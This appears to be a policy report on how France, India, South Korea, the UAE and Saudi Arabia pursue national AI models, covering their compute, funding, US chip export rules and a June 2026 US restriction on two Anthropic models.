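Mistral has also begun to run its own data centres. In June 2025 it announced a computing service with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data centre with 13,800 of them at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Each chip has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so the site would have the equivalent of around 35,000 H100s, or 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Mistral also sells computing power, so its researchers have to share its chips with customers.

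Much larger projects are at an earlier stage. Mistral, Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX announced a campus at Fouju, near Paris, that could eventually draw 1.4 gigawatts. They don't expect it to start operating before 2028. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the French government announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, most of it for data centres. Like the totals in the index, that figure is a poor guide to how many chips French researchers can use now.

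France's public supercomputers are much smaller. A French presidency document quoted by CNAS lists Jean Zay, Adastra and Alice Recoque as the country's three major machines. Jean Zay gained 1,456 H100 chips in its last big extension, and scientists across the country apply for time on it. In 2022 an international group of researchers used 384 of its older chips to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Few universities had trained a model that large. Alice Recoque, a joint European machine with a budget of about €550 million, is meant to be far more powerful, but it will also serve climate science, physics and other fields.

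These machines can't train a model to compete with frontier models, but they could do a good deal of post-training. Jean Zay's H100s have about 116 terabytes of memory in total, and adjusting every weight in a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 45 terabytes. The difficulty would be getting a large enough share of the machine for months at a time.

Outside estimates put Mistral well behind the best Chinese developers. BCG's range of three to ten months behind the frontier overlaps with the lag of the best open models, but there is a more recent comparison. In August 2026 South Korea's science ministry announced that Motif 3, a model from a Korean startup, had scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis compiles from tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and office work. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry described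 it as the highest-scoring model from any country other than the United States and China. Mistral's best model must therefore have scored lower, even though Mistral had more money and far more chips than the startup.

Other governments' choices suggest that Mistral has lost ground as a supplier too. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, counted six national model projects that used Mistral's models, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. The last of these began in February 2025, and no others followed that year, while Alibaba's Qwen gained one national project each quarter. Qwen's four projects are too few to prove much, and a country may choose a base model for its licence or languages rather than its ability. Chavez also notes that Morocco has since chosen Mistral to help develop models for Arabic, Darija and Amazigh.

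There is little public evidence about how much Mistral uses agents in its own research. Its engineers very probably use Vibe, the coding agent it sells, but that is help with programming. Mistral hasn't published anything like OpenAI's count of agent-workdays, which would show whether agents run a large share of its experiments. It has enough chips to try having agents do so, since running Kimi K3 on the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would use less than 0.5% of the chips at the Bruyères-le-Châtel site.

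### India

CNAS counts 11 Indian projects in the index, more than for any other country, and four of India's infrastructure programmes began in the first half of 2026. The largest effort is the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024. Its five-year budget is about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.2 billion), which is less than OpenAI will spend on compute every nine days in 2026.

The mission stretches its budget by subsidising rented chips instead of building a national data centre. Private cloud companies own the chips, and the government pays part of the rent for approved users. By the end of 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips at an average of 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. In February 2026 the government promised another 20,000. That makes India's pool larger than Mistral's, but it mixes several kinds of chip and is shared by startups, universities and government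 bodies.

No single developer can use the whole pool for research. Sarvam AI, the first company the mission chose to build a national model, received 4,096 H100s for six months. OpenAI had about 400 times as much computing power at the end of 2025, and could use it year-round. The mission has since selected 11 other developers. The largest award, about 990 crore rupees ($115 million), went to BharatGen, a group of public universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

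Sarvam has tried both adapting an open model and training from scratch. Its first large model under the new programme, Sarvam-M, came out in May 2025 and was adapted from Mistral Small, a French open-weight model. Some Indian critics asked why a company with public backing for a national model had started from a foreign one. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen presented Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model also trained from scratch.

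A model with 105 billion parameters is larger than most of the from-scratch models in the index, but less than 4% the size of Kimi K3. The Korean ministry's announcement implies that no Indian model had reached 47 on the Intelligence Index by August 2026, and CNAS places all the national models trained from scratch far behind the frontier. Neither gives a lag in months. Sarvam has focused on Indian languages and speech. A cheap model that understands callers in Tamil or Odia may be more useful to a public service than a more capable model that doesn't, but it wouldn't bring India much closer to the frontier.

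India is short of researchers partly because many emigrate. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that only about a fifth of those from India had stayed there. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, two of the eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, took their first degrees in India and made their careers in the United States. Sarvam's founders, however, came from AI4Bharat, a group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that had spent years on models for Indian languages. A few such groups can produce a company, but they don't have enough researchers to staff a dozen competing laboratories.

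Research agents would only partly relieve this shortage, because they are best at engineering and India already has many software engineers. They might still help Sarvam's experienced researchers test more ideas, but there is no good public evidence that Sarvam or BharatGen uses them this way.

At the mission's average price, renting 64 chips to run a copy of Kimi K3 would cost a little over $400,000 a year, close to the pay of one junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic. The best chips cost more than the average, but one copy could serve many agents at once. India's subsidised rents make it one of the cheapest places to test whether open research agents can speed up a national programme.

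### South Korea's contest

South Korea organised its programme as a competition, launched in June 2025 with the goal of reaching at least 95% of the performance of leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). That August, the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, according to The Asia Business Daily. The ministry would give them chips, data and help with hiring, and remove one team every six months until two were left.

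The ministry required the teams to train their own models without reusing weights from any earlier model. Around New Year 2026, the head of another Korean startup accused Upstage of breaking this rule by deriving its model from one by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage opened its training records to outside inspection, and its accuser apologised. Naver, however, had taken the image-processing part of its model, including the trained weights, from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that this was a standard component and that the core of the model was its own.

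DigitalToday reports that in January the ministry found Naver Cloud's test scores high enough to pass, but ruled that it failed the independence requirement. NC AI was eliminated in the same round, so the contest lost two teams instead of one. LG led with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The ministry then held an extra selection and added Motif Technologies, a startup it had passed over the previous summer.

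Motif went on to build the model that scored highest of the four on the Intelligence Index, an international measure, but the ministry eliminated Motif. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores as 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The index decided only a quarter of the points in the second round. The table shows the rest of the scoring, taken from *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026), a Korean news report on the ministry's figures.

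| Part of the second evaluation | Points available | Average of four teams | Highest score | Team with highest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | 9.5 | 11.9 | Motif |
| Tests by a Korean public agency | 15 | 13.1 | 13.4 | SK Telecom |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.8 | 29.5 | LG |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 10.5 | 11.6 | SK Telecom |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.0 | 7.6 | LG |

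Motif's model scored 16 points higher than LG's on the index, but this gave it a lead of only about 4 points in the contest. The ministry said Motif lost those points elsewhere mainly because its model seemed less usable and less widely applicable. Rewarding usability makes sense if the aim is to spread AI through Korean industry, but it is an odd way to choose the team most likely to approach the frontier. Motif objected and asked for its detailed scores, but in October LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were still the only teams in the contest.

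Some observers suspected that teams had tuned their models to the published tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* that the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation. That makes Motif's score more credible, though a model can still do better on the index than on the work its users need.

### How the Korean teams used open models

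Two of the contestants have published technical reports that show how much a team can build with modest computing power. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active for each token. The company trained it from scratch on 512 Nvidia B200 chips over about 70 days. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters, 13.2 billion of them active.

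A common rule of thumb is that training takes six computing operations per active parameter per token. SK Telecom's A.X K2 was pre-trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, so its run took about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. Motif 3 was trained on 12.5 trillion and took about 1.0 × 10^24. Both totals are far below 10^26, the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to separate frontier developers from the rest. Motif 3 used about 60% as much computation as A.X K2 but scored 12 points higher on the index, so design and training choices evidently matter a lot at this scale.

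Neither company started from another developer's weights, but both relied heavily on open models. They used DeepSeek's method for compressing a model's working memory and the Alibaba Qwen team's method for filtering its attention to earlier text. SK Telecom also generated some of its training data with its own models and "stronger open-source models", and took much of its English text from a collection published by Nvidia. The ministry's rule barred foreign weights but allowed foreign methods and training on foreign models' answers. That seems sensible if the purpose is to learn how to train a model, but it means that models built "from scratch" are much less independent than the phrase suggests.

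SK Telecom and Motif both improved on techniques they borrowed. SK Telecom found a more efficient way to introduce a technique from DeepSeek and Zhipu that lets a model process only the most relevant parts of a long document. Motif combined DeepSeek's memory compression with a method for cancelling out irrelevant text. In experiments on models of around 10 billion parameters, this combination reached the same prediction error with 9.2% less data.

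Motif also ran into a problem with a published design it adopted for passing information between a model's layers. At the full size of Motif 3, the design repeatedly amplified some signals until they became far too large. Motif fixed this by gradually halving one multiplier during training. Research agents that could run only small tests might have missed the problem, and Korea now has engineers with experience of it.

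SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens of text to choose from but not enough computing power to train on all of them, so it used a small model to grade documents for quality and difficulty and kept the best. Its model, A.X K2, did better than its predecessor across the board despite being trained on less data. Most of the gain therefore came from better choices about data and design, which agents could help make.

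The reports describe a good deal of automation, but not full research automation. SK Telecom had models write practice examples and grade documents. Motif used an early version of its model to find typical mistakes and produce training examples that corrected them. It then trained seven specialist models and distilled their skills into a single model. People designed these procedures and chose the experiments, and there is no clear public evidence that any of the Korean teams has handed that work to agents.

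### The chips and the new frontier project

Each remaining team has about 1,000 B200s for the second half of 2026, up from around 768 in the first. The announcement was unclear about whether the three teams would share the 1,000 chips, but a ministry official quoted by 안 valued the support at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months. That works out to about $7 per chip-hour if each team gets 1,000 chips, which is high but believable, or about $20 if each gets a third as many.

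At $7 per chip-hour, A.X K2's pre-training run would have cost only about $6 million. But if SK Telecom had 768 chips for the entire first half of the year, the run used about a quarter of their computing time, while OpenAI's final training runs used roughly a tenth of its computing time in 2024. A Korean team can therefore train a respectable model but has little computing time left for the failed experiments that lead to a better one. Its 1,000 chips have less than a seven-hundredth of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

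By August the ministry had concluded that the contest could not close the gap. Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because Korean models were so far behind the frontier. Kim (2026) noted that LG had expanded its model to 750 billion parameters while foreign developers were moving to two or three trillion. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that "what was lacking was our strategy", since American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the government designed the contest.

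The South Korean government plans a second programme alongside the first. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the government will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, possibly through a new company, and expects private investors to match that amount. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. The ministry aimed to invite applications in December 2026, as soon as parliament approved the budget, and to choose recipients in February.

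Ryu Je-myung, the South Korean vice minister in charge, has dropped the promise of reaching 95% of the frontier. He told reporters that matching the richest American companies was unrealistic, but that Korea might come close to the best Chinese open models with about 5 trillion won from the government and the same amount from business. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that experts were still working out a specific target.

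Even the lower goal looks ambitious. The combined $7 billion would cover about seven weeks of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending. If we generously assume that each Rubin chip does the work of ten H100s, the 10,000 chips would still provide only 6% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But Korea would give one project ten times as many chips as each contestant has now, and the chips would be newer. Motif's score suggests that Korean engineers could make good use of them. The Chinese developers will have improved their models by the time Korea's new one is ready, so Ryu's target amounts to a steady lag behind developers who are themselves some months behind the frontier.

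The two programmes may also interfere with each other. The first contest will choose its two winners in February, after applications for the second are due to open. Each winner is still due to receive 1,000 chips throughout 2027, and may either apply to join the frontier project or adapt its models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that companies and public bodies would use the contest's models once a better Korean one existed (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae answers that many industries need something cheaper, faster or more specialised than a frontier model. Both could be right, in which case Korea should keep the small models and stop judging them by how close they come to the frontier.

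Either programme could easily accommodate open research agents. One copy of Kimi K3 on 64 chips would use about 6% of the chips that each finalist will have in 2027, and ten copies would use about 6% of the frontier project's chips. The two programmes could compare the agents' suggestions at different scales, and engineers who have just trained large models would be available to check them.

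## What do Gulf money and energy buy?

France and South Korea have engineers who can train large models but too few chips for their experiments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can pay for very large data centres and supply them with electricity, but they have few AI researchers and need American permission to import the best chips. Extra labour raises research output most where there is a lot of computing power per researcher. If they can import enough of these chips, the Gulf states therefore have more to gain from research agents than most other middle powers.

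### Scarce researchers and cheap power

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and over 90% in Israel. Unlike research agents running on local chips, people who moved to Abu Dhabi for a job can easily leave. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, gives them a reason to.

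Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030 and may give middle powers their best leverage. But cheap electricity saves little compared with the cost of a data centre. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. If power cost three cents less per kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi than in Texas, the saving would be about $260 million a year, or less than 1% of the $30 billion that the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is due to cost.

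The Gulf's larger advantage was that it could build quickly, and the war has put that in doubt. Just Security draws on a model in which connecting a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre before the war took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. The model then adds a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year. With those changes, a data centre in the UAE probably earns less than one in the United States. On a $30 billion project, the insurance alone would cost $150 million a year, more than half the saving on electricity in the example above.

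### Planned and finished data centres

The UAE's largest project is a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus in Abu Dhabi, announced during President Trump's visit (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, is developing it. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, involves the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco and Japan's SoftBank.

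At full size, the campus would have about as much power as the $500 billion frontier project that Leicht doubts Europe and its allies will ever build. It could use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE now does, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. But Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that in December 2026 G42's data centre company, Khazna, had just finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and was beginning to commission them. Those 200 MW are 4% of the planned total and about a tenth of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

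The rest may differ from the original plan. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials now expect to spread later phases across the country and may put some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

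Saudi Arabia's programme centres on HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. In May 2025 HUMAIN planned to build up to 500 MW of data centre capacity over five years. By September 2026 it was aiming for more than 6 GW and hoping to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Much less is under construction. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) describe two of the sites in the table.

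| Project | Planned capacity | Progress |
|---|---:|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | First 200 MW built and entering commissioning, December 2026 |
| Khazna data centre, Ajman, UAE | 100 MW | Nearing delivery, December 2026 |
| HUMAIN, all Saudi sites | More than 6 GW | Some Nvidia Blackwell chips delivered, December 2025 |
| HUMAIN campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction, September 2026 |
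| HUMAIN data centre, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender, October 2026 |

Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports the Ajman project alongside the Abu Dhabi one.

HUMAIN's financing also shows that its chips lag far behind its plans. In November 2026 a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend HUMAIN up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). An investment blog post, Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), splits this into $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 MW, and $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 GW.

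Besides Amazon's damaged sites, the region already had computing power owned by Microsoft. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had shipped the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE and had licences for another 60,400, which together would equal about 26,000 H100s. American companies therefore owned much of the computing power that Emiratis could use before the new campus opened.

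### The models the Gulf has trained

Abu Dhabi has trained large models for longer than most middle powers. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and Falcon 180B that September. TII trained the 180B model from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, more than twice as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K2 three years later.

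Falcon 180B was then one of the largest open models in the world. TII's later models are much smaller, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters. Small models suit phones and cheap servers, but the change also took TII further from the frontier as Chinese open developers approached it.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, has concentrated on reasoning models. In September 2025 it released K2 Think with G42, building on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-32B. The team trained the model on worked solutions and used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. To answer a question, the model makes a plan, writes several answers and keeps the best. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that K2 Think's training data had included about half the problems in one of the mathematics tests used to evaluate it. MBZUAI then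 trained its own 70-billion-parameter base model, K2-V2, and built the next version of K2 Think on that.

| Model | Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023), Falcon-H1 (2025) | TII | From scratch |
| Jais 13B (2023) | G42, MBZUAI and Cerebras | From scratch |
| Jais 70B (2024) | G42 | Meta's Llama 2 |
| K2 Think (2025) | MBZUAI and G42 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| K2 Think V2 (2026) | MBZUAI | MBZUAI's own K2-V2 |
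| Early versions of ALLaM (2024) | Saudi data and AI authority | Mostly Meta's Llama 2 |

HUMAIN has since taken over ALLaM, an Arabic model, and uses a 34-billion-parameter version in its chatbot. If the South Korean ministry's claim about Motif 3 is right, no Emirati or Saudi model had reached 47 on the Intelligence Index by August 2026. But the UAE has shown that it can both adapt an open model and train its own, though with small teams. There is little public evidence that TII, MBZUAI or HUMAIN uses agents to run a large share of its research.

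### American conditions on the chips

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, model how spending turns into control over AI and apply the model to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A country's control over its own models, M, depends on what it spends on them and on its data and computing capacity:

M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, up to a maximum of 1

Here x is spending on models, and a measures how well the country turns money into ability. D and C are its data and computing capacity, each between 0 and 1, and θ sets how much the two together add. Computing capacity rises with spending in the same way, with diminishing returns. If a given sum raises C to 0.63, twice that sum raises it to 0.86.

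Singh and Sengupta treat the Gulf states as having looser budgets than India, which lets those states keep spending when returns are low. They also assume that money buys computing capacity (C), but in the Gulf, Washington decides how many chips a buyer may have. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that only the United States can supply high-end chips at scale. A limit on chips lowers C whatever the budget, which also makes spending on data less useful.

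The American conditions have changed several times. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* says that in 2024 the Biden administration let Microsoft supply advanced AI technology to G42 on the condition, among other things, that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology companies. In the 2025 campus deal, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

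The first licences, issued in November 2025, allowed G42 and HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the US government to publish those requirements and noted that a single gigawatt needs about 500,000 chips. Eight months later, according to Just Security, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42.

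In July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced case-by-case licensing with a list of approved recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the rule:

- UAE government agencies can import AI chips without a licence. This doesn't cover state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors and grantees.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42 can do the same until 6 April 2027. If they haven't "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list.
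- Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, can import chips for their UAE operations with no expiry date.
- MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, still needs licences, but the department intends to review them favourably.

Any other buyer in the UAE needs a licence, and a shipment is exempt only if all its end users are approved. The rule sets no quota for American companies. It names neither TII nor MBZUAI, and it is unclear whether either counts as a government agency or as a grantee. TII and MBZUAI, which have trained most of the UAE's open models, may therefore have a weaker claim to chips than Oracle.

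Just Security describes the new access as "near-unfettered" and says that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), reads the rule more narrowly and stresses that it doesn't generally ease exports of AI chips to the UAE. The first description is accurate for G42, and the second for UAE buyers in general. But G42 keeps this access for only nine months unless it becomes a US company, and Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define what that means.

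Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. البيان's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling them shares. If they did acquire a majority, the UAE would be giving up control of its national champion to secure the company's supply of chips.

Saudi Arabia, however, is outside the favoured group of countries, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), so the July rule left HUMAIN dependent on licences. The Commerce Department finalised another AI export rule in November 2026, as Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*.

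The UAE's exemption is also politically vulnerable, because a later administration could remove it as quickly as the Trump administration granted it. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule.

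### Who controls a chip in Abu Dhabi?

Suppose Oracle operates a chip for OpenAI in a building Khazna owns. OpenAI decides which model runs on the chip, Oracle can cut off access to the chip, and both companies must obey American law. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in 2025 that American companies would operate the campus's data centres. The UAE owns the land, supplies the power and could in principle seize the building. But it would then have chips without OpenAI's models, and no prospect of buying more chips.

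The UAE has much more control over a chip that G42 owns and runs. It can load any open model, and American officials can't easily stop a machine they don't operate. But they can block the next shipment, as with Japan's Noetra cluster. The earlier licences also limited Chinese users' remote access to the machines, and Just Security argues that those limits no longer apply to exempt shipments. The rule does keep the controls that forbid certain uses and users worldwide.

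The UAE's agreement to cut AI ties with China may conflict with this plan, because the best open models are Chinese. It is unclear from the published terms whether downloading Kimi K3 would count as a tie. K2 Think used Alibaba's weights four months after the 2025 deal without any known penalty, which suggests Washington tolerated it then. If Washington objected in future, G42 could switch to American open models, but its lag would be longer.

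Iran also has some power over the chips, since it can destroy them. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. A laboratory could keep copies of its models and data abroad, but it couldn't easily replace 35,000 chips.

### What the Gulf's shares in AI companies are worth

Gulf funds have also bought into the companies that build frontier models. The main publicly known stakes are:

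| Investor | Company | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | Shares since October 2024 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion funding round, February 2026 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | xAI | Shares since December 2024 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Took part in a $13 billion round, September 2025 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | Shares since December 2024 |
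| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | xAI | $3 billion, February 2026, later exchanged for SpaceX shares |

These are minority stakes. HUMAIN's $3 billion was about 1% of xAI's reported value. The companies haven't published the full terms, but no Gulf investor is publicly known to have the right to appoint a majority of directors or to receive a model's weights. In 2024 a company linked to Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX.

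Even ordinary voting shares would give a Gulf fund little control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. Both arrangements exist partly to stop investors from directing the company, so a fund could not use its votes to guarantee itself access.

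MGX and the Qatari fund were both Anthropic shareholders in June 2026, but the suspension still applied to users in Abu Dhabi and Doha. A contract would secure access more firmly than shares. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, but its right to use OpenAI's models until 2032 comes from a separate contract. A Gulf government could try to negotiate a similar one, ideally with a copy of the weights on its own machines. It would have less to offer than Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's early computing power, and the US government could still forbid the transfer of the weights.

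Shares may still buy some informal influence. In a memo that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek Gulf money despite his misgivings. He acknowledged that the prospect of further investment could give such investors some soft power. A company that needs to raise tens of billions of dollars has a reason to listen to MGX. This influence might help with the price of a service or the location of a data centre, but it is a weak guarantee in a crisis. The shares are better as a financial hedge, because a state that falls behind in AI would at least receive part of the leaders' profits.

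### The case for a Gulf research programme

The 35,000 Blackwell chips licensed for G42 would provide about as much computing power as 88,000 H100s. That is only 5% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but it is two and a half times the capacity of Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel and close to that of South Korea's planned frontier project. Running ten copies of Kimi K3 would take less than 2% of the chips. Researchers at TII and MBZUAI, who have trained large models, could choose problems for the agents and check their results.

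The programme could grow quickly if the campus does. If G42 received a fifth of the full 5 GW, as in the preliminary agreement, it could power 350,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips. That would be between half and three-quarters of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, though OpenAI will have far more by the time the campus is complete. No other middle power has a plausible plan to give one company that much computing power.

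Abu Dhabi can also commit money faster than the coalition Leicht imagines. Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42, chairs MGX and advises the president on security, so he doesn't need agreement from several parliaments to fund a laboratory for ten years. If agents could replace most of the 3,000 technical staff in Leicht's plan, the UAE would have to recruit only the senior researchers, whose salaries it could afford. A model built this way could plausibly stay close to the best open models, though probably not to the best closed ones.

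### The case that the Gulf is a landlord

So far the Gulf's contracts point mainly towards hosting and selling computing power. In October 2026 HUMAIN announced an expansion of up to 84 MW with Nvidia, or about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of this is for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) says the rest would arrive in two stages, with 14 MW of Blackwell chips starting in late 2026 and 20 MW of the newer Vera Rubin chips for HUMAIN's cloud service in mid-2027. That would leave HUMAIN with about 12,000 of the chips, many of which its cloud customers would use.

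The companies' own plans put little emphasis on frontier research. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export business. Just Security finds that most new Gulf deals are for applying existing technology, and that Saudi officials were already emphasising applications over training before the war. When Gulf investors want advanced research, they often look abroad. MGX has invested with Mistral in a data centre near Paris, and G42 has signed preliminary agreements with AMI Labs, AI researcher Yann LeCun's company, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026).

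There are good commercial reasons for this. An American tenant pays rent from the first day, brings its own models and makes it easier to obtain chips. G42's own research laboratory would use chips that the company could otherwise rent out, and it would take years to earn anything. The more the UAE depends on American tenants and investors, the harder it will be to put its own laboratory first.

For now the landlord description fits the evidence better, especially in Saudi Arabia. But if Abu Dhabi reserved even 10,000 of G42's licensed chips for TII and MBZUAI, and Washington accepted them as users, their researchers would have about ten times as many chips as each finalist in South Korea's contest. The UAE already has the money to do this, so the outcome depends on how Abu Dhabi wants to use its chips and what Washington will allow.

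## Will capable open models keep being released?

Open models became more attractive to many governments in June 2026, when the United States cut foreigners off from the best closed models. But governments that turn to open models depend on developers continuing to release them, and most of the best come from a few Chinese companies.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, only days before the US government restricted their export. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a smaller group. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). That included citizens of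 allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The licence requirement was the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

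The stated reason was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might let people use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) describes two possible triggers. On 9 June, the head of AISI's red team, which attacks models to test them, announced that his team had jailbroken Fable 5 within a few hours. The Wall Street Journal reported instead that Amazon's chief executive had called senior officials after his researchers got information from the model that could help in cyberattacks. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had it too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that Anthropic's chief executive had declined.

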